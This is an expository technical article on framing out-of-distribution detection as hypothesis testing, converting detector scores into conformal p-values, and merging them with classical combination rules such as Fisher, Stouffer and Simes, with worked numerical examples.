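# Combining several statistical tests into one out-of-distribution decision

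## Out-of-distribution detection as a hypothesis test

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the kind of data its developers built it for. It is needed because an ordinary classifier assigns every input to one of its known classes. A network trained to tell cats from dogs labels a photograph of an aeroplane "cat" or "dog", often with high confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. An OOD detector runs beside the model and flags such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can take over.

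Researchers have proposed many numerical scores for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Each works on some kinds of OOD input and fails on others, so it makes sense to run several and combine their results into one decision. If we frame OOD detection as a hypothesis test, we can use the methods statisticians have long studied for combining tests.

### The null hypothesis

A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that we reject only on strong evidence. For a single input X, the null hypothesis (H₀: X ~ P) is that X comes from the reference distribution P, and the alternative (H₁: X ≁ P) is that it comes from a different distribution. X is in-distribution if the null is true and OOD if it is false. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) defines the task as detecting test samples from a different distribution but leaves the meaning of "distribution"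 to the application, so the user must decide what counts as P.

The alternative hypothesis covers very different events. In a semantic shift, inputs belong to classes absent from the training data, like the aeroplane above. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same but look different, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. Developers have plenty of samples from P but seldom any from the shift that will actually occur, so they can make guarantees about how often a detector wrongly flags in-distribution inputs. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022) point out in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a guarantee about how often it catches OOD inputs requires some prior knowledge of those inputs.

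Testing a batch of inputs together can reveal a shift too slight to detect in any single input. *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) compares a reference window of known in-distribution examples with a test window of recent inputs. The null hypothesis is that both windows come from the same distribution. Images have too many dimensions to test this directly, so the method computes one score per input and compares the two sets of scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest difference, over all cut-offs, between the two windows' shares of scores below the cut-off. For example, if 30% of reference scores and 55% of recent scores lie below some value, and no other cut-off gives a wider gap, the statistic is 0.25.

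### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A score turns an input into a single number. Here, larger numbers mean "more abnormal". For example, a score might follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on in-distribution images, and have the same spread but a mean of 2 on images from a new camera.

The detector flags an image when its score exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 1.645, it flags 5% of in-distribution images, which is its false-alarm rate, or type I error. It also flags 64% of the new camera's images, which is its power, or detection rate, against this shift. Lowering the threshold increases the power but also causes more false alarms. At 1.28, the power is 76% and the false-alarm rate is 10%.

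The p-value of an input is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a score at least as extreme as the one observed. An image that scores 2.1 has a p-value of 0.018, because in-distribution images score that high only 1.8% of the time. Flagging every image with a p-value of 0.05 or less gives the same decisions as the threshold of 1.645, but a p-value means the same thing whatever the units of the score. A p-value is valid if, under the null, it falls at or below any level t with probability at most t, so rejecting at 0.05 keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 5%. In practice, the exact distribution of in-distribution scores is unknown, so detectors must estimate p-values from held-out in-distribution data.

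AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores as more abnormal than a random in-distribution one, which is 0.92 in the example and 0.5 for guessing. Since a working detector has only one threshold, papers usually also report the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. The names for this rate are confusing because many authors treat in-distribution inputs as the "positive" class. "FPR95" is then the share of OOD inputs accepted as in-distribution when the threshold passes 95% of in-distribution inputs (36% in the example), and "TNR at 95% TPR" is the share detected (64%). *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) counts OOD inputs as positive and calls the 64% "TPR95".

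### Six common scores

Most OOD scores reuse numbers that a classifier already computes. A neural network turns an image, layer by layer, into vectors of features. Its final layer turns the last feature vector into one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. An input is more suspect when the probability of its predicted class is lower. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) defines the energy score as −T · log Σ exp(fᵢ/T), where the fᵢ are the logits and T is a constant. This score retains the overall size of the logits, which softmax divides out. In one pair of images from the paper's experiments, the maximum softmax probability was 1.0 for the in-distribution image and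 0.99 for the OOD one, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

Other scores use the features. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Mahalanobis distance to this task. It measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, accounting for how the features vary together. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) introduced the Gram-matrix deviation, which measures how far the correlations between features fall outside their range on training images of the predicted class. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest training example in feature space. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) favoured it in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* because it needs no assumption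 about the shape of the feature distribution.

Likelihood, the probability density that a generative model assigns to an input, can fail badly as an out-of-distribution score, even though it seems the most direct one. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that likelihood alone cannot identify the training set or inputs like it. Models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

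### Why one test is not enough

Sun and colleagues ran four of these scores on a single network trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of OOD images each score detected at a 5% false-alarm rate, with one column for each source of OOD images.

| Score | SVHN (house numbers) | LSUN (scenes) | iSUN (scenes) | Textures | Places365 (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 40 | 55 | 45 | 34 | 38 |
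| Energy | 46 | 90 | 72 | 45 | 57 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91 | 32 | 94 | 77 | 17 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 72 | 82 | 75 | 73 | 52 |

The Mahalanobis distance detects nine in ten of the SVHN house numbers but one in six of the Places365 scenes. Energy does far better than the Mahalanobis distance on LSUN and far worse on SVHN. The nearest-neighbour distance has the best average of the four scores but is not the best on any single dataset. Someone who chooses it for its average will therefore get a result on SVHN almost 20 points below the best score's.

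The ranking also changes with the network. In experiments by Magesh and colleagues, at a 10% false-alarm rate, the energy score detected 42% of house numbers and 97% of LSUN scenes with the DenseNet architecture, and 73% and 81% with ResNet34. The network's training task matters too. In the fetal-ultrasound experiments of *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection* (2025), features from a network trained to recognise the scanner were much better at revealing a strong change in image quality.

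In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain that a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. When they trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Scores based on logits have another weakness, because they measure the classifier's uncertainty about the label. A classifier is rightly unsure about many ordinary ImageNet photographs because they contain several objects, yet it may label an out-of-distribution image with full confidence. On photographs of striped textures, the logit scores did no better than chance.

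Knowing the shift in advance would make detection much easier. Li and colleagues found that restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the features most relevant to a given OOD set raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average, but the features that helped with one OOD set hurt detection on others. When the shift is unknown, the reason to combine detectors is that, as Dadalto and colleagues argue, they make errors in different parts of the data space, so at least one of several is more likely to classify a given input correctly.

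The argument for combining scores assumes that they fail on different inputs, which is not always true. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis distance to the maximum softmax probability. The sum helped some models on texture images but gave no clear advantage on two other OOD sets. If OOD and in-distribution inputs have the same features, no score computed from those features can separate them. To estimate how often this happens, the team trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both kinds. Even with the largest network they tried, its AUROC was more than five points below perfect on a hard set of near-ImageNet images. The best possible detector might outperform a linear classifier, so the true ceiling may be higher, but any combination of scores from one network has a ceiling.

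### Rejecting if any null is false, or only if all are

Suppose a detector computes several scores. The null hypothesis for each score is that it follows the distribution it has on in-distribution inputs. The global null is that all these nulls are true, as they are when the input is in-distribution. It is false if any one of them is false, so Magesh and colleagues declare an input OOD if their procedure rejects at least one individual null.

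Adding the scores is risky because their shifts can cancel. Suppose two independent scores both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on in-distribution inputs, and a shift moves their means to 1 and −1. The sum has the same distribution as before, so at a 10% false-alarm rate a test on the sum catches 10% of the shifted inputs, no better than flagging at random. A test that flags the input when either p-value is 0.05 or less catches about 26%. If the shift instead moves both means to 1, the test on the sum is better and catches about 55% of the shifted inputs, compared with 45%, but nobody knows beforehand which way the scores will move.

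Small p-values are evidence against the global null, though there may be only one among many large ones. But small p-values also occur by chance. If ten independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, about 40% of in-distribution inputs will trigger at least one false alarm. A test of the global null therefore requires stronger evidence from each component than a single test would.

Haroush and colleagues test whether an image belongs to at least one of the classifier's known classes, computing one p-value per class. Unlike the global null, their null is a union, which is true if any of the class hypotheses is true and may be rejected only when all of them are false. The decision therefore depends on the largest p-value. If the p-values are 0.003 for "cat", 0.40 for "dog" and 0.62 for "truck", the image is clearly not a cat, but it could well be a truck, so there is no alarm. If the same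 three p-values came from three scores for the global null, 0.003 would be enough for an alarm because it is below 0.05 divided by three.

The largest p-value needs no correction for the number of classes. If the image is a truck, the truck p-value is 0.05 or below at most 5% of the time, and the largest p-value cannot be that low unless the truck p-value is too. This holds for any number of classes and any dependence among their p-values. However, the test loses power because it misses OOD images that resemble even one class.

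Haroush and colleagues also consider testing only the class that the network predicts. This takes less computation, but the hypothesis then depends on the data, which weakens the false-alarm guarantee. The false-alarm rate is at most α times the probability of a correct prediction, plus the probability of a wrong one. For a network with 95% accuracy and α = 0.05, this bound is almost 10%. A rejection means that the image is OOD or that the network has misclassified it, and researchers disagree about which of these a detector should find.

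### A shifted input or an untrustworthy output

The null hypothesis X ~ P does not involve the model. Magesh and colleagues object that it describes the older problem of outlier detection, whereas the user of a given model wants to know whether to trust its output. Under their null hypothesis, the input and its true label together follow the joint distribution of inputs and the model's predictions. An input can violate this by coming from a different distribution or by having a label that the model fails to capture.

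Magesh and colleagues' definition is hard to apply directly because the true label is unknown when the input arrives. The model's prediction has to replace the label, and the training data have to replace the joint distribution. If a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the definition then no longer depends on the network, because its predictions match the labels. They conclude that a good test also needs quantities from inside the model, such as intermediate features. Their test compares a new input's scores with those of held-out in-distribution inputs, whether or not the model classified those inputs correctly. The choice of definition therefore makes little difference to what is computed.

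Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the model's errors the target of detection, calling an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong. To test how well OOD detection catches these errors, they simulated a perfect OOD detector in 54 scenarios, combining 27 OOD datasets with two networks. Even when the OOD images showed entirely new classes, the detector in most cases missed more than 7% of the model's errors, because the model also errs on ordinary test images. On covariate shifts and deliberately manipulated images, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct predictions. They also question whether "in-distribution" has a clear boundary. When they brightened CIFAR-10 test images step by step, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, with no clear point at which the images became OOD.

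The opposing camp holds that it is meaningful to ask where an input came from, and that doubt about the label is a poor way to answer. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) make the most recent case for this view in *Position*. They show that when M networks vote, their disagreement can add at most log M to the measured uncertainty, however strange the input is. If all the networks are confidently wrong, it adds almost nothing. They want a model of the inputs alongside the classifier. Li and colleagues agree that the classifier's uncertainty is a poor test but reject that remedy. They argue that deciding whether x is OOD requires comparing its density under P with its density under the alternative, so the density under P alone is not enough. In one of their experiments, a density model of ImageNet features detected OOD images better when it fitted the in-distribution data worse. The first camp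 therefore has a clear question but, so far, no score that answers it directly.

The right definition depends on the use. A hospital needs to test the inputs to find out whether its scanner has drifted, but it needs to predict errors to intercept wrong diagnoses. Hendrycks and Gimpel listed these as separate problems in 2016. The reference data partly determine which definition a detector follows in practice. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified training images before fitting one simple detector, it caught slightly more of the model's errors (77% instead of 75%), with almost the same precision. The rules for merging p-values are the same under either definition, but the result means something different. If a detector flags a brightened photograph of a cat that the network still labels "cat", the flag is correct when the goal is to test the inputs but a false alarm when the goal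 is to predict errors.

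## Turning different scores into comparable p-values

Out-of-distribution scores come in different units, so a detector that uses several of them must first put them on a common scale, such as p-values. Ranking a new score among held-out in-distribution scores gives a valid p-value, whatever the shape of the score's distribution. The number of held-out examples limits how small that p-value can be, which matters when several tests share one allowed false-alarm rate.

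### Why raw scores cannot be added

Scores differ in scale. In Liu and colleagues' pair of images, the energies differed by 4.08 but the maximum softmax probabilities by only 0.01. An unweighted sum of the two scores therefore depends almost entirely on energy, even if maximum softmax probability is the better detector.

The scores also differ in direction. The maximum softmax probability falls for suspicious inputs and the Mahalanobis distance rises, so one of them must change sign. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes a software package, nonconform, that converts every score so that higher means more anomalous. The package can infer the direction for detectors it recognises, and users can set it for the rest. A sign error is easy to miss because the false-alarm rate on in-distribution data stays at its intended level, even though the test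 now flags the most ordinary inputs instead of the strangest.

The third difference is the shape of the distribution. One score may follow a bell curve, another may have a long tail on one side, and another may have two peaks. Changing the units does not remove these differences.

### Min-max scaling, z-scores and quantiles

Min-max scaling replaces a score s by (s − min)/(max − min), where the minimum and maximum come from reference data. It aligns only the end points. If 999 reference scores lie between 0 and 10 and one is 100, the 999 scaled scores all lie between 0 and 0.1. Scaled scores for new inputs can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1, as they did when Dadalto and colleagues took the minimum and maximum from held-out data. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) reports a training run in which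 the normalisation range was zero, so every normalised score was undefined even though the raw anomaly maps were finite.

A z-score subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. This corrects for differences in location and spread but not for skewness, heavy tails or multiple peaks. Suppose one score follows a bell curve and another an exponential distribution, which has a long right tail. The first has a z-score above 3 on 0.13% of in-distribution inputs, and the second on 1.8%. A cut-off of 3 for both scores would therefore produce about fourteen times as many false alarms from the second.

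Quantile normalisation replaces a score with the share of reference scores at or below it, given by the empirical distribution function. When large scores are suspicious, the p-value is the share at or above the observed score. The transformation corrects for differences in location, spread and shape, so each score becomes roughly uniform between 0 and 1 on in-distribution data.

Quantile normalisation doesn't remove the correlation between two scores. It doesn't make a useless score informative either, since even a random number has uniform p-values. It also discards the distance between scores, so a score just above the largest reference value gets the same p-value as one a thousand times larger.

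Dadalto and colleagues compared the three methods on 14 detectors for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC (%) when the combined score is the mean, the most suspicious or the least suspicious of the 14 normalised scores.

| Normalisation | Mean | Most suspicious | Least suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 89.1 | 87.9 | 85.6 |
| z-score | 89.3 | 87.4 | 86.7 |
| Quantile | 89.3 | 88.5 | 86.5 |

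The choice of normalisation hardly matters when the scores are averaged, and quantiles help most when a single extreme score determines the result. The best individual detector reached 88.4. On this evidence, the main reason to prefer quantiles is that, unlike the other two methods, they give a result with a known distribution on in-distribution data.

### The conformal p-value

Dadalto and colleagues use the plain share of reference scores, so an input more extreme than all of them gets a p-value of exactly zero. The conformal p-value avoids this with a small correction. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study its use for outlier detection. With n calibration scores and a test score s, it is

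p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

If 3 of 99 calibration scores are at least as large as s, the p-value is 4/100 = 0.04.

The proof of validity assumes exchangeability, which means that reordering the scores does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. If the test input is in-distribution and no two scores are equal, the test score is one of n + 1 exchangeable values, so its rank R is equally likely to be any number from 1 (the largest score) to n + 1. The p-value is R/(n + 1). It is at most α when R is at most (n + 1)α, which happens with probability ⌊(n + 1)α⌋/(n + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This probability is never more than α. With n = 50 and α = 0.05, for example, the test flags ranks 1 and 2, so the false-alarm rate is 2/51, or 3.9%.

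The added 1 includes the test score in its own comparison group. Without it, the p-value would be zero whenever the test score was the largest, which happens for one in n + 1 in-distribution inputs. The test would flag these inputs even at a level of one in a billion. The false-alarm rate is also too high at ordinary levels. With 100 calibration scores and α = 0.05, the uncorrected version flags a test score if it is among the six largest of the 101 scores, so its false-alarm rate is 6/101, or 5.9%.

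The proof does not depend on how good the score is. A poor score still gives valid p-values, but they are rarely small for OOD inputs. The guarantee is also marginal, which means it holds on average over calibration sets. The false-alarm rate for any one set can be higher or lower.

In-distribution p-values should be close to uniform, so a second held-out sample can be used to check the calibration. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, give an example of calibration failing. Physicists searching for a new particle often calibrate on events with masses just outside the range of interest. In a public dataset of simulated collisions, the classifier's score depended on mass, so background events inside the range looked more anomalous than those outside it. The resulting p-values implied an excess of about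 46 standard deviations, all of it from background. Reweighting the calibration events removed the excess.

### Why the calibration data must be held out

Exchangeability also fails when the calibration scores come from the model's own training data. Training fits the weights to those examples, so they tend to score as more normal than new inputs from the same distribution. A new in-distribution input then ranks too high, and its p-value is too small. An extreme case is using the distance to the nearest training example as the score. Each training example is its own nearest neighbour, at distance zero, so almost every new input ranks above the entire training set.

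*Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection* (2025) uses a toy detector to isolate the problem. The detector divides two-dimensional data into bins and picks the one with the largest surplus of points. Evaluating that bin on the same data gave miscalibrated p-values, and using an independent sample corrected them. The drawback is that a fixed amount of data must then be split between the two samples.

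Haroush and colleagues merge p-values from inside a network in several stages and use training data as the reference for all but the last. Once fixed, the early stages amount to one complicated score, which the detector computes in the same way for calibration and test inputs, so only the final number needs calibrating on held-out images for the test to be valid. Haroush and colleagues checked this with 800 calibration images per class and 200 others, whose p-values were close to uniform. When the final stage used training data instead, some p-values for one network were too small. Holding data out reduced power almost not at all. Across twelve combinations of network and datasets, the average detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate was 98.1% either way.

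The scoring rule must also stay fixed once training ends. Hennhöfer and colleagues name five detectors in the widely used Python library PyOD that break this condition, including COPOD and ECOD. Conformal p-values computed from these detectors' scores are not guaranteed to be valid.

### Two-sided p-values and ties

Some scores are suspicious when they are either very high or very low. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10 can give images of house numbers a high likelihood, so a test for low likelihood alone misses them. A two-sided p-value covers both cases and is twice the smaller of the two one-tailed p-values. Haroush and colleagues use two-sided tests for the channels of a network, whose activations can be abnormally high or low.

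The doubling corrects for having run two tests, but it reduces power when the direction is known. In the earlier example of the new camera, a two-sided test at a 5% false-alarm rate detects 52% of the camera's images, compared with 64% for the one-sided test.

Ties occur when a score takes few distinct values or computer arithmetic rounds it. Because the formula uses "≥", every tied calibration score counts as at least as extreme as the test score. This keeps the p-value valid but can make it needlessly large. If a test score ties with 9 of 99 calibration scores and none is higher, its p-value is 0.10. Breaking ties at random avoids this problem.

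### The smallest possible p-value

A conformal p-value computed from n calibration inputs cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1). With 1,000 calibration inputs, the minimum is 1/1001, or about 0.00100. Suppose a detector computes 14 scores and applies the Bonferroni rule, which flags an input if any p-value is at or below α divided by the number of tests. At α = 0.01, that threshold is 0.01/14, or about 0.00071. This is below the smallest possible p-value, so the detector never flags any input.

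For K tests at level α, the floor must satisfy 1/(n + 1) ≤ α/K, which gives

n ≥ K/α − 1.

The example needs at least 1,399 calibration inputs, or 2,799 if the p-values are two-sided. The table gives the minimum for one-sided tests.

| Number of tests | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 99 | 999 |
| 5 | 99 | 499 | 4,999 |
| 14 | 279 | 1,399 | 13,999 |
| 100 | 1,999 | 9,999 | 99,999 |

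Tests on individual channels reach this limit quickly. Haroush and colleagues note that if a layer has more channels than there are calibration inputs, its Bonferroni-corrected p-value is always 1. They use a different rule within layers, but still attribute their detector's weaker results on CIFAR-100 to having too few samples for the number of channels, since that dataset has few images per class.

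The floor also affects batches. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) considers 1,000 inputs tested against 1,000 calibration inputs with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The procedure flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values, for the largest k at which the kth p-value is at most αk/m, where m is the batch size. At α = 0.10, the floor means that it flags either at least ten inputs or none. With a perfect score, it detects on average only 3.1% of the OOD inputs when the batch contains five, but all of them when it contains ten.

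With the minimum number of calibration inputs, detection is possible but unreliable. At n = 1,399, the 14-score detector fires only if a test score exceeds every calibration score. Suppose an input has a score that only 0.05% of in-distribution inputs would match or exceed. Its exact p-value, 0.0005, is below the threshold of 0.00071. Yet about half of all calibration sets of this size contain at least one score that high, and with those sets this score cannot trigger the alarm. With 13,999 calibration inputs, the chance that this score triggers the alarm rises to 83%.

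Hennhöfer and Preisach give a general rule for this noise. If the exact p-value is u, the conformal p-value is too large by (1 − u)/(n + 1) on average, and for small u its relative standard deviation is about 1/√(nu). The precision of a small p-value therefore depends on nu, the expected number of calibration scores beyond the test score. In the example, nu is 0.7 for the smaller set and 7 for the larger, and even the larger set leaves a relative standard deviation of about 38%.

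### Remedies for small calibration sets

One remedy is to use the same data for fitting and calibration, but to score each example only with a detector that was not fitted on it. Cross-conformal methods divide the data into, say, ten parts and fit the detector ten times, each time leaving out one part and scoring it. Bootstrap versions use random resamples instead. Hennhöfer and colleagues include both in nonconform. Both methods give finer p-values from the same data, but they require repeated fitting, and their guarantees are weaker than the exact one for a separate calibration set.

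Another option is to fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and read the p-value from it. Nonconform offers a kernel density estimate, which can produce arbitrarily small p-values but has no finite-sample guarantee. A more specific choice, from extreme-value theory, is to fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the scores above a high threshold. *permApprox* (2026) uses this distribution for permutation tests, which reshuffle the data to obtain reference values and have a similar floor on their p-values. If 5% of reference values exceed the threshold, and the fitted curve gives a probability of 0.004 that such a value is at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.05 × 0.004 = 0.0002.

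Such a p-value relies on the curve being right where there are no data. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) fits the same distribution to calibration scores and warns that the estimated threshold can be too low, because the sample is finite and the curve only approximates the tail. It uses a confidence interval for the threshold instead. The guarantee then depends on that interval's accuracy.

Smoothed conformal p-values remove the floor without assuming a curve. Let A be the number of calibration scores above the test score, E the number equal to it, and U a random number between 0 and 1. The smoothed p-value is

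q = (A + (E + 1)U) / (n + 1).

The formula predates *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* (Deng and Fu, November 2026), which works out when it is safe to use with many tests. For a single test, q is exactly uniform under the null, even with ties. If we pool the n + 1 scores and group equal values, the test score falls in a given group of size g with probability g/(n + 1), and q is then uniform on an interval of that length. These intervals cover the range from 0 to 1 without overlapping, so q is uniform over the whole range.

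With smoothing, the 14-score detector can flag an input using 1,000 calibration inputs. If one score exceeds every calibration score, its smoothed p-value is uniform between 0 and 1/1001 and falls below 0.00071 about 71% of the time. But the same input can get different decisions on different runs.

Each smoothed p-value requires the usual exchangeability and a random draw independent of the scores. When a batch shares one calibration set, Deng and Fu need a further assumption to control the false discovery rate (the expected share of false alarms among flagged inputs). The calibration scores and the in-distribution test scores must be jointly exchangeable, given the OOD scores.

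The random draws must also be independent of the scores. Giving the smallest draws to the most extreme inputs keeps the smoothed p-values in the same order as the scores, but in simulations with 19 calibration scores and 1,000 tests at a nominal level of 5%, it raised the false discovery rate to between 31% and 36%. Independent draws kept the rate near 2.5%.

Deng and Fu also measured power on a normally distributed score, using a shift that raised its mean by 1.5 standard deviations. With one fixed set of 50 calibration scores and a threshold of 0.05, ordinary conformal p-values detected 37% of shifted inputs, smoothed ones detected 42%, and p-values computed from the true distribution detected 44%. With 500 calibration scores, smoothing made almost no difference.

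The noise from the calibration sample remains in either case. For an input whose exact p-value is 0.05, that noise has a standard deviation of about 0.030 with 50 calibration scores and 0.010 with 500. Smoothing moves an untied p-value by at most 0.020 with 50 scores and 0.002 with 500, and it adds no information about the tail. Deng and Fu conclude that smoothing is generally no substitute for a larger calibration set.

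## Combination rules and the evidence each responds to

Once every score has been converted to a p-value, a combination rule merges the K p-values into a single p-value for the global null. Statisticians proposed the common rules between 1931 and 1986, and all of them give a small result when every p-value is tiny. The rules differ when the evidence is mixed. According to *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007), they typically differ in how they rank a pair of similar p-values against a pair with one high and one low.

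### Seven rules

In the table, p₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ p₍K₎ are the p-values in increasing order. The null distributions hold if the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 under the global null. Scores of the same input are usually correlated, which changes most of these distributions.

| Rule | Statistic T | Null distribution | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tippett | p₍₁₎, the smallest p-value | Beta(1, K) | 1 − (1 − T)^K |
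| Simes | the smallest of K·p₍ᵢ₎/i, for i = 1 to K | uniform | T |
| Fisher | −2 Σ ln pᵢ | chi-square, 2K degrees of freedom | probability above T |
| Stouffer | Σ Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ) / √K | standard normal | probability above T |
| Edgington | Σ pᵢ | Irwin–Hall (a sum of K uniform numbers) | probability below T; T^K/K! if T ≤ 1 |
| Pearson | −2 Σ ln(1 − pᵢ) | chi-square, 2K degrees of freedom | probability below T |
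| Wilkinson | p₍K₎, the largest p-value | Beta(K, 1) | T^K |

Most of the null distributions take one step to derive. All K p-values exceed t with probability (1 − t)^K, which gives Tippett's formula, and all are at most t with probability t^K, which gives Wilkinson's. For a uniform p, −2 ln p has a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so the sum of K independent terms has the 2K degrees of freedom in Fisher's rule. Stouffer's rule uses Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, to turn each p-value into a z-value, so 0.05 becomes 1.645 and 0.5 becomes 0. The sum of K such values has variance K, so the rule divides it by √K. Edgington's rule gives the same decisions as averaging the p-values.

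The Bonferroni rule multiplies the smallest p-value by K. The result is never smaller than Tippett's and is almost the same for small p-values. Wilkinson's rule uses the largest p-value, like the earlier test for membership of at least one class. Under the global null, however, a largest p-value of 0.09 among four is much stronger evidence than in that test, because the combined p-value is 0.09⁴, or about 0.00007.

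Conformal p-values from n calibration inputs are discrete, taking only the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on. *Optimal Adjustment and Combination of Independent Discrete p-Values* (Contador and Wu, 2025) explains that treating such p-values as continuous makes a combined test conservative. For a continuous uniform p-value, −ln p averages 1. With 19 calibration inputs the average is 0.88, so Fisher's statistic is too low and the detector raises fewer alarms than it could. With 1,000 inputs the average is 0.996, and the problem almost disappears. Contador and Wu replace each term in Fisher's statistic with its average over the gap between the observed p-value and the next smaller one. For the smallest possible p-value with 19 calibration inputs, this raises the term from 5.99 to 7.99. They then compare the sum with a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance.

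### One strong signal or several weak ones

Suppose four scores give input A the p-values (0.004, 0.20, 0.35, 0.60) and input B the p-values (0.06, 0.07, 0.08, 0.09). Input A has one strong signal, while input B has four weak ones, none significant at 5%.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Tippett | 0.016 | 0.22 |
| Bonferroni | 0.016 | 0.24 |
| Simes | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| Fisher | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| Stouffer | 0.035 | 0.002 |
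| Edgington | 0.074 | 0.0003 |
| Pearson | 0.075 | 0.0003 |
| Wilkinson | 0.13 | 0.00007 |

At a 5% false-alarm rate, Tippett, Bonferroni and Simes flag only A. Edgington, Pearson and Wilkinson flag only B. Fisher and Stouffer flag both. Fisher's statistic is 17.4 for A and 20.8 for B, both above the cut-off of 15.5, which is the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with eight degrees of freedom. B is stronger evidence than it looks, because four independent p-values all fall at or below 0.09 for only about one in 15,000 in-distribution inputs.

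Fisher's rule handles A because there are only three other tests. Each uninformative test adds 1 on average to −Σ ln p, with random variation, and the cut-off rises to allow for both. With four tests the cut-off is 7.75. If the three uninformative tests contribute 3, the fourth needs a p-value of about 0.0086 to set off the alarm, not far from Bonferroni's 0.0125. With 24 tests the cut-off is 32.6. The 23 uninformative tests contribute about 23, so the last one needs a p-value of 0.00007, while Bonferroni requires 0.0021, thirty times larger.

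Fisher and Stouffer also treat contrary evidence differently. Owen (2009), in *Karl Pearson’s Meta-Analysis Revisited*, notes that once some of the p-values have pushed Fisher's statistic past its cut-off, no other p-value can bring it back below. In Stouffer's sum, a p-value near 1 becomes a large negative number and can cancel the effect of a small p-value. If the last p-value in A changes from 0.60 to 0.99, Fisher's combined p-value rises from 0.026 to 0.037, but Stouffer's rises from 0.035 to 0.22. This matters in OOD detection because models trained on CIFAR-10, for example, can give images of house numbers a high likelihood, and a one-sided test for low likelihood then returns p-values near 1.

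### Benjamini–Hochberg on the scores of one input

Magesh and colleagues present their detector as a multiple-testing procedure. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the K scores of a single input instead of to a batch of inputs, comparing the i-th smallest p-value, p₍ᵢ₎, with αi/K. The detector flags the input if any p-value is at or below its threshold.

This procedure is equivalent to the Simes test. It rejects at least one hypothesis exactly when p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ αi/K for some i. Multiplying both sides by K/i gives K·p₍ᵢ₎/i ≤ α, so the condition holds exactly when the smallest of these values, Simes's statistic, is at most α. For input B at α = 0.10, the four thresholds are 0.025, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.10. The first three p-values are above their thresholds, but the fourth, 0.09, is below 0.10, so the detector flags the input. The Simes p-value of 0.09 gives the same decision. Magesh and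 colleagues also divide the thresholds by a constant that allows for dependence and a finite calibration set, which makes their detector stricter than Simes.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is best known for controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false. For an in-distribution input, every null hypothesis is true, so every rejection is false. That share is then 1 if the procedure rejects anything and 0 otherwise, so the false discovery rate equals the false-alarm rate.

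Simes's rule is never less powerful than Bonferroni's, because i = 1 gives the Bonferroni condition and the other values of i only add ways to reject. For two independent tests, Bonferroni's rule rejects if either p-value is at most α/2, which gives a false-alarm rate of α − α²/4. Simes's rule also rejects if both p-values lie between α/2 and α, which adds α²/4 and brings the rate to exactly α. Its false-alarm rate is also exactly α for any larger number of independent tests. Fisher's method can still be more powerful when many signals are about equally strong, as for input B.

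### Scores that move in opposite directions

Magesh and colleagues give the earlier example, in which a shift moves two independent scores either in opposite directions or together, to justify their choice of rule.

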